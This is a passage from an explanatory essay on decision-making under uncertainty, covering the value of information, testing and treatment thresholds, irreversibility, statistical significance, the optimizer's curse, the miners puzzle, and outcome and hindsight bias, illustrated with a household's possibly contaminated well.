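
Without the test, the household must choose a whole row, and the better row adds up to 1. With the test, it can choose the smaller figure in each column, which gives 0.185 + 0.25 = 0.435. Choosing column by column can't be worse than choosing a row, because the household could always pick the same row in every column.

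Good's proof says this in general terms, with utilities in place of losses. For each act and each possible result, let

g(act, result) = sum over all hypotheses of [P(hypothesis) × P(result, given the hypothesis) × utility of the act if the hypothesis is true]

The two expected utilities are then:

Choosing now = the highest value, for any one act, of [the sum over all results of g(act, result)]

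Looking first = the sum over all results of [the highest value of g(act, result) for any act]

Looking at the evidence before choosing is always at least as good as choosing without it. It is better unless the same act would be best whatever the result, as when the household takes the 70% test.

The theorem is about what a person can expect before seeing the evidence, so free evidence can still mislead them on a particular occasion. It also has conditions, which Skyrms illustrates in *The Value of Knowledge*. One condition is that looking must not change the thing being examined. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it, but he tests it by lighting it, which uses it up.

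For more evidence to be worth waiting for, people must also expect to respond properly to what they learn. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option. More ordinarily, a patient who knows that a harmless spot on a scan would frighten them into an unnecessary operation may be right to refuse the scan, even if it is free.

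The theorem also depends on Savage's version of expected utility. It can fail under *evidential decision theory*, which rates an act by how good the world is likely to be given that one has done it, even if the act doesn't cause the good outcome. Suppose that a good predictor of people's choices has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. You can also take a second box containing $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is a sign that it contains the million. They would turn down a free look inside it before choosing, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and doing that is a sign that the closed box is empty.

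Another exception concerns people whose evidence doesn't justify a single credence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result doesn't hold for people with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under several plausible rules for choosing.

None of this matters much to the household, because testing its water doesn't affect the water. Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds even when people learn nothing as definite as a test result, as long as they expect their later credence to equal their present one on average. The household's test meets this condition, because a 0.185 chance of moving to 0.514 and a 0.815 chance of moving to 0.006 average out at 0.10, its present credence.

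### When to test and when just to act

Tests usually have drawbacks, such as expense, delay, discomfort or risk. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* therefore recommends testing only when the probability of disease is between two limits. Below the *testing threshold*, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing.

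Suppose the test of the well costs 0.2 units. If p is the probability of contamination, the expected losses are:

Drink unboiled = 50p

Boil = 1

Test first = 0.2 + [0.95p + 0.10(1 − p)] × 1 + 0.05p × 50 = 0.3 + 3.35p

Drinking unboiled and testing are equally good when 50p = 0.3 + 3.35p, which makes the testing threshold about 0.006. Boiling and testing are equally good when 0.3 + 3.35p = 1, which makes the test-treatment threshold about 0.21. The household's credence of 0.10 lies between them, so it should test. If the test cost 0.6 units, testing would be best only between about 0.015 and 0.09, and the household should boil without testing.

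Great uncertainty is therefore not enough to justify a test. Someone who thinks the well is 50% likely to be contaminated could hardly be less sure, but this test wouldn't benefit them even if it were free, because they should boil the water whether the result is positive or negative.

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) applies the two thresholds to doctors who decide partly by intuition. In this model, a doctor who relied entirely on intuition would compare how bad the possible mistakes felt and ignore how likely they were. Such a doctor would never gain from a diagnostic test, because a test is meant to change a probability that the doctor doesn't use.

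Someone who can keep gathering evidence must repeatedly choose whether to decide now or learn more. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes an economic model in which a firm can adopt a new technology, reject it, or pay to learn more. The firm should keep learning while the expected benefit lies between a lower and an upper threshold. These thresholds move closer together as uncertainty falls, because there is less left to learn.

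### Waiting before an irreversible act

Someone can act now and still look for more evidence. The household can boil its water today, send a sample to a laboratory, and stop boiling if the result is good. When people say "let's wait until we know more", they often mean leaving things as they are, which for the household would mean drinking the water unboiled.

The case for waiting is stronger when an act is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wilderness. Preserving the area leaves open the option of developing it later, whereas development is permanent. If people might learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra advantage that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Economists call this *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, it arises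 only when uncertainty and irreversibility are combined with an opportunity to learn.

Suppose the household now knows that its well is contaminated. The cause might be a recent flood, in which case the well will recover, or a leak deep underground, in which case it won't. The household thinks these are equally likely. A water company offers to connect the house to the mains if the household permanently fills in the well. The connection is worth 100 units. Keeping the well is worth 140 if it recovers and 40 if it doesn't, an average of 90. If the household had to make a final decision now, it should accept the offer.

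But suppose the cause will be clear in a year, the offer will still be open, and managing until then loses 5 units. If the household waits, it is equally likely to end up keeping a well worth 140 or taking a connection worth 100. That averages 120, or 115 after subtracting the 5, which is 15 units better than filling in the well now. If the household could learn nothing during the year, waiting would lose 5 units.

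Whether to wait also depends on the cost of reversing the decision. If reopening a filled-in well would cost less than 10 units, the household should fill it in and accept the connection now, then reopen the well if the water recovers. If reopening it would cost more, the household should wait.

Irreversibility doesn't always favour leaving things alone. Nobody can undo the effects of drinking contaminated water, but a household that boils its water can stop whenever it likes. A government deciding whether to regulate a pollutant may lose an ecosystem if it waits to learn more, but if it acts early, factories may have to buy specialised equipment that they can't resell. Either choice may have consequences that can't be reversed, so the government has to compare what it would lose in each case.

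### Should statistical significance decide?

Medical researchers have traditionally used a different test of whether the evidence is good enough to act on. They usually call a difference between two treatments *statistically significant* if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatments were equally good. When a result misses this standard, researchers often conclude that doctors shouldn't adopt the new treatment yet.

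In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest average *net benefit*, whether or not its advantage over the alternatives is statistically significant. Net benefit is the value of the health a treatment produces minus what it costs. Uncertainty about net benefit matters only to the separate decision of whether to collect more information.

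The argument depends on patients having to receive something. A health service that rejects a new treatment because its advantage isn't statistically significant has chosen the old one, which the evidence suggests is worse. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a blog post about Claxton's article, adds that it doesn't matter which treatment is current practice. Wrongly keeping the old treatment is as harmful as wrongly adopting the new one if patients lose the same amount of health.

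Vickers and colleagues give the example of a statistician who has to catch a bus to the railway station. Past data suggest that one bus has a 70% chance of arriving in time for the train and the other has a 67% chance, a difference that is far from statistically significant. The statistician should obviously take the bus with the 70% chance, because choosing any other way, such as by tossing a coin, gives a lower chance of catching the train.

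Dakin and Wordsworth's *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited* discusses a Scottish trial of 580 couples with unexplained infertility. Compared with doing nothing, insemination led to six more live births for every 100 women, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09). An analyst who treated it as zero would recommend doing nothing, because that is cheaper. But each additional birth cost an estimated £5,604, and surveys found that people would pay between £10,000 and £1 million for one. On Claxton's view, the health service should therefore offer insemination. If a birth is worth £10,000, removing all the uncertainty would be worth up to £11.4 million across the United Kingdom, so it might also be sensible to pay for another trial.

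The main reply to Claxton is that adopting a treatment can limit later choices and research. Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, compare three policies for a treatment that looks promising: adopt it without further research, adopt it and run a trial, or delay adoption and run a trial. If adoption is expensive to reverse, delay may be best, as it was for the household that considered filling in its well. To reverse adoption, a health service may have to rewrite its guidelines and move patients to another treatment. Adoption can also make a trial harder to run, because few patients will agree to a 50% chance of missing a treatment they could ask for.

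Dakin and Wordsworth think that a nasal steroid for children with glue ear may be such a case. In a trial of 217 children, it cost £347 for each additional child cured, which would be good value if a cure is worth £1,000. But the researchers could be at most 65% certain that it cured more children than a placebo did, and when they measured quality of life instead of cures, the placebo did better. Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that it may be right to use the drug only in research for now. The better reasons for this are that the result depends on how one measures success, and the cost of reversing the decision. The 65% isn't a good reason in itself, since boiling the water is the right choice with only a 10% chance of turning out best.

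This reply changes Claxton's rule, but statistical significance still doesn't determine whether to wait. Delay is worthwhile when the expected value of the research exceeds its costs, and *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) includes in those costs the health patients lose while they go without the new treatment. It could therefore be right to wait after a significant result, or to adopt a treatment after an insignificant one.

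Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, want drug regulators to use a similar rule. They would call evidence "substantial" when patients would lose more health by waiting for further research than the research would save. In their example, a new drug probably cures 65% of patients and the standard treatment 55%. They calculate that a two-year delay for a trial would lose 127.4 years of good health and save 435.5, so the regulator should wait. The rule is sensible, but the calculation wrongly assumes that the trial will leave the drug's estimated cure rate at 65% and only make the figure more precise. A regulator who expected that would approve the drug either way and gain nothing from the trial, which can be useful only if it might show that the standard treatment is better.

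Demanding statistical significance can also make trials larger than they need to be. Graves, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, repeatedly drew smaller samples from the data of a trial of 710 heart patients, some of whom received text messages encouraging them to live more healthily. Most samples showed a significant fall in cholesterol only when they contained at least 500 patients, but even with 100 patients, every sample indicated that the programme would save money and improve health.

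That result is weaker than it looks, because Graves and colleagues drew all their samples from a trial in which the messages had worked, so the samples were bound to show a benefit on average. A planner with data on only the first 100 patients couldn't have known that the full trial would give the same result. A stronger example is their account of streptokinase, a drug for heart attacks. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the probability that it reduced deaths was already above 97.5%. By 1988, researchers had run 36 trials with 36,974 patients, and the conclusion was the same. The later trials might still have been useful if they persuaded doctors who would otherwise have refused to use the drug, but that is different from finding out whether it works.

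Claxton's rule also requires putting costs and benefits on a single scale. When nobody can do that convincingly, Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, recommends basing the decision on all the available results, not just the statistically significant ones. This advice is vaguer, but it avoids treating a result just short of significance as no result at all.

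### Why the best-looking option usually disappoints

A decision-maker who always picks the option with the highest estimated value will usually get less than estimated. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each one independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages about 0.85, so someone who picks the top option and trusts its estimate will expect about 0.85 on average and get 0. With 30 such options, the highest estimate averages about 2. An option can rank first because it is good or because it was overestimated, so the top estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

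Choosing that option can still be right. If the estimates are equally reliable and the analyst had no earlier reason to favour any option, the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected value. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are far apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 because they had miscalculated the size of this effect, but the corrected results showed the same pattern.

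The curse can lead to a bad choice when the decision-maker compares the winner with something whose value is already known. Suppose that adopting any of the three options in the example means giving up 0.5, while doing nothing means giving up nothing. The winner's estimate of 0.85 seems to justify adopting it, but its true value is zero, so adopting it would lose 0.5.

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and to move unreliable estimates further. Suppose that the true values of new treatments average 0, with a variance of 4 (the square of the standard deviation). If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the expected value of a treatment after a trial is

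estimate × 4 / (4 + variance of the trial's error)

A small trial with an error variance of 12 estimates one treatment's benefit at 8, and a large trial with an error variance of 1 estimates another's at 5. The adjusted values are 2 (8 × 4/16) and 4 (5 × 4/5), so the second treatment is the better choice despite its lower estimate. Claxton's rule also selects the second treatment if "average net benefit" means the average given everything one knows, but it selects the first if the term means the raw result of each trial.

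Graves and colleagues accept that small trials can exaggerate a treatment's benefits and that this may have happened with the text messages. They also cite a review of ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) found that it was no better than the alternative, or was worse. Overestimates from early trials may explain some of those reversals, though doctors may have adopted other practices without any trial.

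The same problem affects organisations that use data to design policies. A common method is to fit a model to past data and use it to predict how people would have fared under a new policy. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn that this method overstates how well the policy will work, using refugee matching as their case study. If researchers choose each person's placement because the model predicts a good result there, they will tend to pick placements where its predictions are too high. Checking the policy against the same model won't reveal this, because the check will repeat the model's errors.

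## How a decision can be right when its premise is false

The household boils its water for a month, and then a laboratory reports that the well was clean all along. Someone says boiling was a mistake because it rested on a false premise.

Suppose a household boils its well water because it estimates a 10% chance of contamination, and a laboratory later reports that the water was clean. The premise "the water is contaminated" was false, but the household never relied on it and thought it unlikely. It relied on the 10% estimate, and one clean well doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. If a hundred wells each had a 10% chance of contamination, about 90 would be clean. Given what the household knew when it chose, boiling had the lower expected loss, and the laboratory's report doesn't change that.

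This defence works only if 10% was a reasonable estimate. Suppose the family next door read a letter from the council reporting that one in ten wells in the valley had failed inspection, but ignored it because their water tasted fine. They put the chance of contamination at 1%, which is below the 2% threshold, and drank the water unboiled. Their arithmetic was correct, but their evidence didn't support the 1% estimate, so they chose badly even if their well is clean.

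In *What We Together Do*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) calls an act "subjectively right" if it is what a person ought to do given what they have reason to believe. He adds that unreasonable beliefs can't justify what someone does.

Sometimes a careful person believes outright something that is false. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. She studies the evidence and concludes that treatment A will cure the patient and treatment B will kill him, but the reverse is true. If she gives A, she acts on a false belief and the patient dies. Yet she had good reason for the belief, and giving B would have been reckless.

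A careless estimate can also lead to the right option, though the reasoning is still poor. Someone who ignores the council's letter and guesses that the well is 50% likely to be contaminated will boil the water, as they should, because boiling is the right choice across a wide range of probabilities.

### Two senses of "ought"

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "ought" in these cases. In the *evidence-relative* sense, a person ought to do what they should do given the evidence they have, and in the *fact-relative* sense, what they should do given all the facts. If the well is clean, the household ought to boil the water in the evidence-relative sense but drink it unboiled in the fact-relative sense. Many philosophers call these senses "subjective" and "objective", but "subjective" can mislead, because people can be wrong about what their evidence supports.

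Acting on the evidence is different from acting on one's best guess about what one fact-relatively ought to do. The household's best guess would be to drink the water unboiled, which is 90% likely to turn out best. A well-known case about trapped miners shows even more clearly why following such a guess is bad advice.

### The miners

Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* describes a hundred miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Water is rising, and the rescuer's evidence makes the two shafts equally likely. Blocking the miners' shaft would save everyone. Blocking the empty shaft would send all the water into the other one and drown everyone. If the rescuer blocks neither, both shafts will partly flood and ten miners will die. Donald Regan described an earlier version in a footnote to a 1980 book, and in the version in Parfit's 1988 draft, the rescuer can save ten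 miners, nine or none.

| | Miners in A (probability 0.5) | Miners in B (probability 0.5) | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The argument runs as follows:

1. On the rescuer's evidence, the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.
2. Blocking either shaft would therefore save 50 miners on average, and blocking neither would save 90.
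3. All that matters here is how many miners survive.
4. So the rescuer evidence-relatively ought to block neither shaft.
5. Wherever the miners are, blocking their shaft would save ten more of them than blocking neither.
6. So blocking neither is not what the rescuer fact-relatively ought to do, and the rescuer knows this.

A person can therefore be right to choose an option they know is not the best one. Unlike boiling the water, blocking neither shaft has no chance of turning out best.

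The conclusion would hold even if the probabilities in step 1 were quite different. Blocking shaft A would save more miners on average only if the rescuer were over 90% sure that they were in it, so someone who was 80% sure should still block neither. Step 4 assumes that the rescuer should save as many people as possible on average, but a more cautious rule would favour blocking neither even more strongly. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) has a version that uses money instead of lives. One box contains $9. Of two other boxes, one contains $10 and the other is empty. Someone who can take only one box, and has no idea which holds the $10, should take the $9.

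Philosophers now widely accept that the rescuer should block neither shaft. Parfit's explanation is that when the best outcome is too hard to reach or too dangerous to try for, a person should settle for a worse one.

In a 1991 article, Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

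Jackson's case differs from the miners case in how little Jill could gain by gambling. Suppose that a complete cure is worth 10 units, partial relief is worth 8, and death is a loss of 10,000. If p is the probability that drug B is the cure, prescribing it is better than prescribing drug A only when

10p − 10,000(1 − p) > 8

which means that p must be above about 0.9998. Jill could be 99% sure that drug B would cure her patient and still be wrong to prescribe it. A doctor who says "I'm nearly certain that B is the best drug, but you should take A" is therefore not contradicting herself.

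### The case for a fact-relative "ought"

Some philosophers think the facts, not the evidence, determine whether an act is right or wrong. G. E. Moore held in 1912 that the right act is the one with the best actual results. This seems unfair to Kiesewetter's doctor, who did everything she could. Moore's answer was that someone in her position acts wrongly but doesn't deserve blame. Parfit's draft makes the same distinction about Hitler's parents, who acted wrongly, in the fact-relative sense, by having a child, but can't be blamed because they couldn't have known what he would do.

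W. D. Ross proposed the view in *The Right and the Good* and rejected it in a later book, as Zimmerman recounts in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*. More recently, Graham (2021) tentatively defended it in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*.

An important argument that "ought" depends on the facts, rather than on a person's evidence, concerns advice. Suppose an engineer picks up a radio signal and learns that the miners are in shaft A. The rescuer, who doesn't know this, asks her what to do. She should answer "You ought to block shaft A", and this seems true. But on the rescuer's evidence, blocking shaft A is a reckless gamble. If "ought" depended on that evidence, the engineer's answer would be false, and she should have said "Block neither." The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote in 1986 that when people ask her for moral advice, she doesn't study what they believe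 but tries to "find out what is the case".

Zimmerman (2006) defends the opposing view that obligation depends on expected value, and in later work he ties it to the evidence a person has at the time. On that view, the rescuer ought to block neither shaft until the engineer speaks, and ought to block shaft A afterwards, because her statement is new evidence. This gives the right instructions at each moment, but the engineer seems to be reporting what the rescuer already ought to do, not changing it. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What Kind of Perspectivism?*, agrees with Zimmerman that obligations depend on a person's perspective, but thinks he has chosen the wrong body of evidence and so can't explain advice from better-informed people.

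A more promising reply is to count the evidence the rescuer will have by the time they must act. The engineer is about to tell the rescuer where the miners are, so "You ought to block shaft A" is already true when she says it. If her radio fails and the rescuer never hears from her, they ought to block neither shaft, which seems right for someone who couldn't have learned more.

The argument from advice also has a one-person version. People who wonder what they ought to do often look for more evidence, which may seem pointless if their present evidence already determines the answer. The expected value of information explains why they look. Asking a neighbour who has tested the well is itself one of the household's options, and it may be the best one given the household's present evidence.

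The main argument against the fact-relative view is that people can't follow it when they lack the facts. In *Guided by the Truth*, Whiting describes the long-standing challenge that facts a person can't know can't inform their deliberation. "Block the shaft with the miners in it" is correct advice, but a rescuer can't use it without knowing which shaft that is. Whiting and Way give a starker case, in which a drug will cure a patient but all the doctor's evidence suggests that it will kill. The fact-relative view implies that she ought to give the drug, even though a doctor who did so would deserve to lose her licence.

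Defenders of the fact-relative view don't recommend giving the drug or guessing where the miners are. In a 2010 article, Graham argued that some wrongs are worse than others, and that a conscientious person will choose a minor wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. On this view, letting ten miners die when the rescuer could have saved everyone is wrong, but a much lesser wrong than drowning a hundred. The rescuer should therefore act as if minimising expected wrongness, which means blocking neither shaft.

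The two sides agree about what a sensible rescuer would do but disagree about whether to call it wrong. This dispute matters to moral theory but doesn't change the advice to the household. Saying that there are simply two kinds of "ought" doesn't help either. Zimmerman suspects that nothing very helpful can be said to people who don't know what they ought to do and wonder how to act, though he notes that the distinction may seem to help them. Someone who has to choose needs the evidence-relative "ought", while the fact-relative one is useful for describing what a fully informed friend would want them to choose.

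### The new miners puzzle

The miners case shows that people should sometimes do what they know they fact-relatively ought not to do. It might still seem that people should do whatever they know they fact-relatively ought to do. For instance, if the rescuer knew that they fact-relatively ought to block shaft A, they should block it.

Muñoz and Spencer argue that even this principle is false. Their argument uses the idea that a person who ought to do something also ought to do whatever doing it involves. Someone who ought to go to Paris, for example, ought to go to France. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuer fact-relatively ought to block shaft A, and so ought to block a shaft. The same conclusion follows if the miners are in shaft B. The rescuer therefore knows for certain that they fact-relatively ought to block a shaft, but they still shouldn't block one.

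One way out is to reject the step from Paris to France, which has some well-known counterexamples. If you ought to post a letter, it sounds wrong to infer that you ought to post it or burn it. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, which would be worse than declining, so perhaps he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer reply that neither problem arises for the miners. Someone who knew where the miners were would have no trouble blocking the correct shaft and would agree that they ought to block a shaft, so the step seems to hold in this case even if it fails in others.

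The puzzle arises because "block a shaft" covers two acts, one that saves everyone and one that kills everyone. Applying the principle only to fully specific acts might therefore help, but Muñoz and Spencer think this restricts it too much. They imagine 100 climbers trapped in one of two caves, each equally likely. If the rescue team goes to the wrong cave first, 50 climbers will die. Ten more will die on the way down unless the team has snowmobiles.

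| | Right cave first | Wrong cave first |
|---|---|---|
| With snowmobiles | 100 saved | 50 saved |
| Without snowmobiles | 90 saved | 40 saved |

The team leader doesn't know which cave to choose, but should certainly send the snowmobiles. "Send snowmobiles" isn't a fully specific act either, since it leaves open where the team goes. It differs from "block a shaft" because it saves ten extra people whichever cave the team tries first. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that a sensible person is guided by knowledge of how good the results would be, not by knowledge of what they ought to do given all the facts.

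They qualify even that in a footnote. Suppose the leader has picked the wrong cave 90% of the time when sending snowmobiles and 50% of the time when not sending them. Sending snowmobiles would then save 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 climbers on average, and not sending them would save 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65. The leader should therefore not send snowmobiles, although they would help in either cave. As with the cracked well cover, comparing the options within each column can mislead when the choice is linked to which column comes about.

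The puzzle is partly about the grammar of "ought". A defender of the fact-relative view might say that "You ought to block a shaft" is just a vague way of telling someone to block the correct one. But people do make the mistake the puzzle describes. Officials facing a crisis may know that one of two policies would end it and the other would make it much worse, without knowing which is which. They may then say "We have to do something" and pick one. One of the policies would be best, but it doesn't follow that they should adopt either.

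### Judging a decision by how it turned out

If a decision can be right and still turn out badly, it is unfair to call it wrong just because of the result. People often show this *outcome bias*, judging a decision by its result when the result is no evidence of how well the person made it.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five experiments on how a decision's outcome affects people's judgment of it. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead with the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05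 when the man died.

Across the matched cases, the average difference was 0.70. Students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of the pairs and higher after a failure in 9%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Every student saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the bias. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said it shouldn't, but their ratings still showed the bias.

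The students might have suspected that a doctor whose patient died had missed something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people about simple gambles on a fair roulette wheel, and told them that the person choosing knew no more than they did. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he took the $200 instead. Participants rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

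Baron and Hershey used medical decisions again in another experiment, with stricter instructions. They told the 29 participants that the doctor who made the decision never performed the operation and had no information that the participants lacked. They also left out the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. The remaining ratings were still 2.9 points higher, on the 60-point scale, when the outcome was good.

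In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, the outcome misled participants who could have judged the decision by its quality. The 111 students were asked to imagine that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them, and that they would each win $20 if the next card was red. An ordinary deck was half red, and a "mystery" deck had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. So a classmate who switched after losing decided better than one who switched after winning. Yet of the students whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. Of those whose classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

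These samples were small, and most participants were students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version.

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The differences are large, at 1.10 standard deviations for the doctor and 0.77 for the patient. Neither study included people who weren't told the outcome, so the results don't show how much success raises the ratings or how much failure lowers them.

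Baron and Hershey's students mostly thought that they should ignore the outcome. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, however, the average answer on a five-point scale for whether outcomes should count was above 4, and only 44 people said that they probably or definitely shouldn't. Those 44 still gave ratings 0.75 points higher after a success. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so rating successes higher didn't violate their own standard. Some may have misunderstood the question, since a good doctor should consider the *possible* outcomes of an operation.

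### Hindsight in negligence cases

Outcome bias can affect even people who know exactly how likely each result was. *Hindsight bias* makes people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, explains that both biases can make jurors judge the people who cause accidents too harshly. Jurors are legally required to consider whether someone acted reasonably given what that person could have known, but they always know that an accident followed.

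Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students listened to actors presenting evidence about a city with a new drawbridge. Ice or debris might get stuck under the bridge in winter and cause a flood, but an operator could prevent this by raising the bridge. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage.

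Some students heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire an operator. Others heard it presented as a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups received the same rule, which follows a formula by the American judge Learned Hand. The city should pay for a precaution that costs less than the damage multiplied by the probability of damage. This makes the action threshold 10%, the same as under Pauker and Kassirer's formula.

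Only 6 of the 25 students at the planning meeting (24%) thought the city should hire an operator, but 29 of the 51 at the trial (57%) held the city responsible for not hiring one. A city that followed the majority's advice before the flood would therefore have lost its case afterwards.

Kamin and Rachlinski also tried to correct the bias. The judge warned about half of the trial group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. This made almost no difference, as 56% of these students held the city responsible, compared with 58% of the rest. In earlier studies that reduced the bias, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened, which takes more effort than listening to a warning.

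The setting could explain part of the difference between the groups, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, invites people to assign blame. Real juries also discuss their verdicts, while these students decided alone. Kamin and Rachlinski left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff has to prove the case, which may have made the students more willing to find against the city. But training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a later study in which professional judges who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable than judges who didn't, and were more likely to find negligence.

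Some of the students may have confused the best estimate before the flood with the best estimate after it. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, which averages 10%. A flood is three times as likely if the higher figure is correct, so after seeing one, they should think that figure 75% likely to be correct. Their estimate for next winter should rise to 0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 5% = 12.5%. That would be a good reason to hire an operator now, but it doesn't mean the city should have used 12.5% before the flood, when it had only the earlier evidence.

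### When an outcome is fair evidence

The outcome can sometimes be good evidence about a decision because, as Baron and Hershey point out, it may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew. If all anyone knows about a space-shuttle launch is that it ended in disaster, it is reasonable to suspect that someone decided badly.

Suppose that an inspector declares a well safe and it turns out to be contaminated. The people investigating haven't seen the inspector's notes. From experience, they think that 20% of inspections are careless, that 10% of the wells that pass a careless inspection are contaminated, and that only 1% of those that pass a careful one are. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, then yields:

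P(careless, given contamination) = (0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.02 / 0.028 = 0.71

The investigators should therefore raise the probability they assign to the inspector having been careless from 20% to 71%. If the well had turned out clean, they should have lowered it only slightly, to about 18.5%. This helps explain why governments hold inquiries into disasters and rarely into policies that worked. But a bad outcome isn't proof of carelessness, since there is still a 29% chance that the inspector was careful and unlucky.

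If the investigators read the notes and find that the inspector carried out every test correctly, they should stop treating the outcome as evidence of carelessness. It was useful only while they didn't know how the inspector had worked. Likewise, everyone at the table knows what evidence the household had and how it reasoned when it decided to boil its water, so the laboratory's report gives them no reason to think less of that decision.

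In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) argues that legal scholars have overlooked this use of outcomes. He gives two conditions for it: the decision-maker may have been in a position to know the risk, and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. A company that designed a dangerous product often meets both.

He illustrates the reasoning with two urns, one containing 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other the reverse. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin and privately shows one group a ball from it. A second group, which hasn't seen the ball, should think it 50% likely to be red. The experimenter puts the ball back, then draws a red one in front of everyone. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, so the chance that the first ball was also red rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. The second group has learned something about what the first group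 knew, just as jurors may learn something from an accident about what a manufacturer knew.

Sanchirico uses this to question the experiments. The city in the drawbridge study had built the bridge and operated it for months, so students might reasonably have assumed it knew more about the danger than the witnesses revealed. Participants who read about the heart operation might have imagined that the doctor had examined the patient and noticed things the description left out. This could also explain why Aiyer and colleagues found a larger effect for doctors than for patients, since a doctor is more likely to have private information about the risks. The objection is weaker for the roulette gambles, where there was nothing more to know.

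He also warns that removing hindsight bias could make verdicts worse. If jurors make too little use of the outcome as evidence of what a defendant knew, the bias might push them back towards the right answer. This is possible, but it would be a coincidence if the two errors were the same size. The experiments don't measure either error in real trials.

Outcomes are more informative when there are many of them. A single clean well is no evidence against a household's estimate that contamination had a 10% chance. But suppose an inspector gives each of 50 wells a 10% chance of contamination, and 20 turn out to be contaminated. The inspector should have expected about five. If the wells were contaminated independently, a result this bad would almost never happen by luck, so the inspector's estimates were probably too low. But if all 50 wells draw on the same underground stream, one leak could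 have contaminated all 20, and the result would be much weaker evidence that the inspector had judged badly.

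## What evidence takes for granted about measurement

The household dips a test strip in its well water, and the strip reads "clean". The strip detects 95% of contaminated wells and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, so the household's credence in contamination falls from 0.10 to about 0.006. Because this is below its action threshold of 0.02, the household stops boiling the water.

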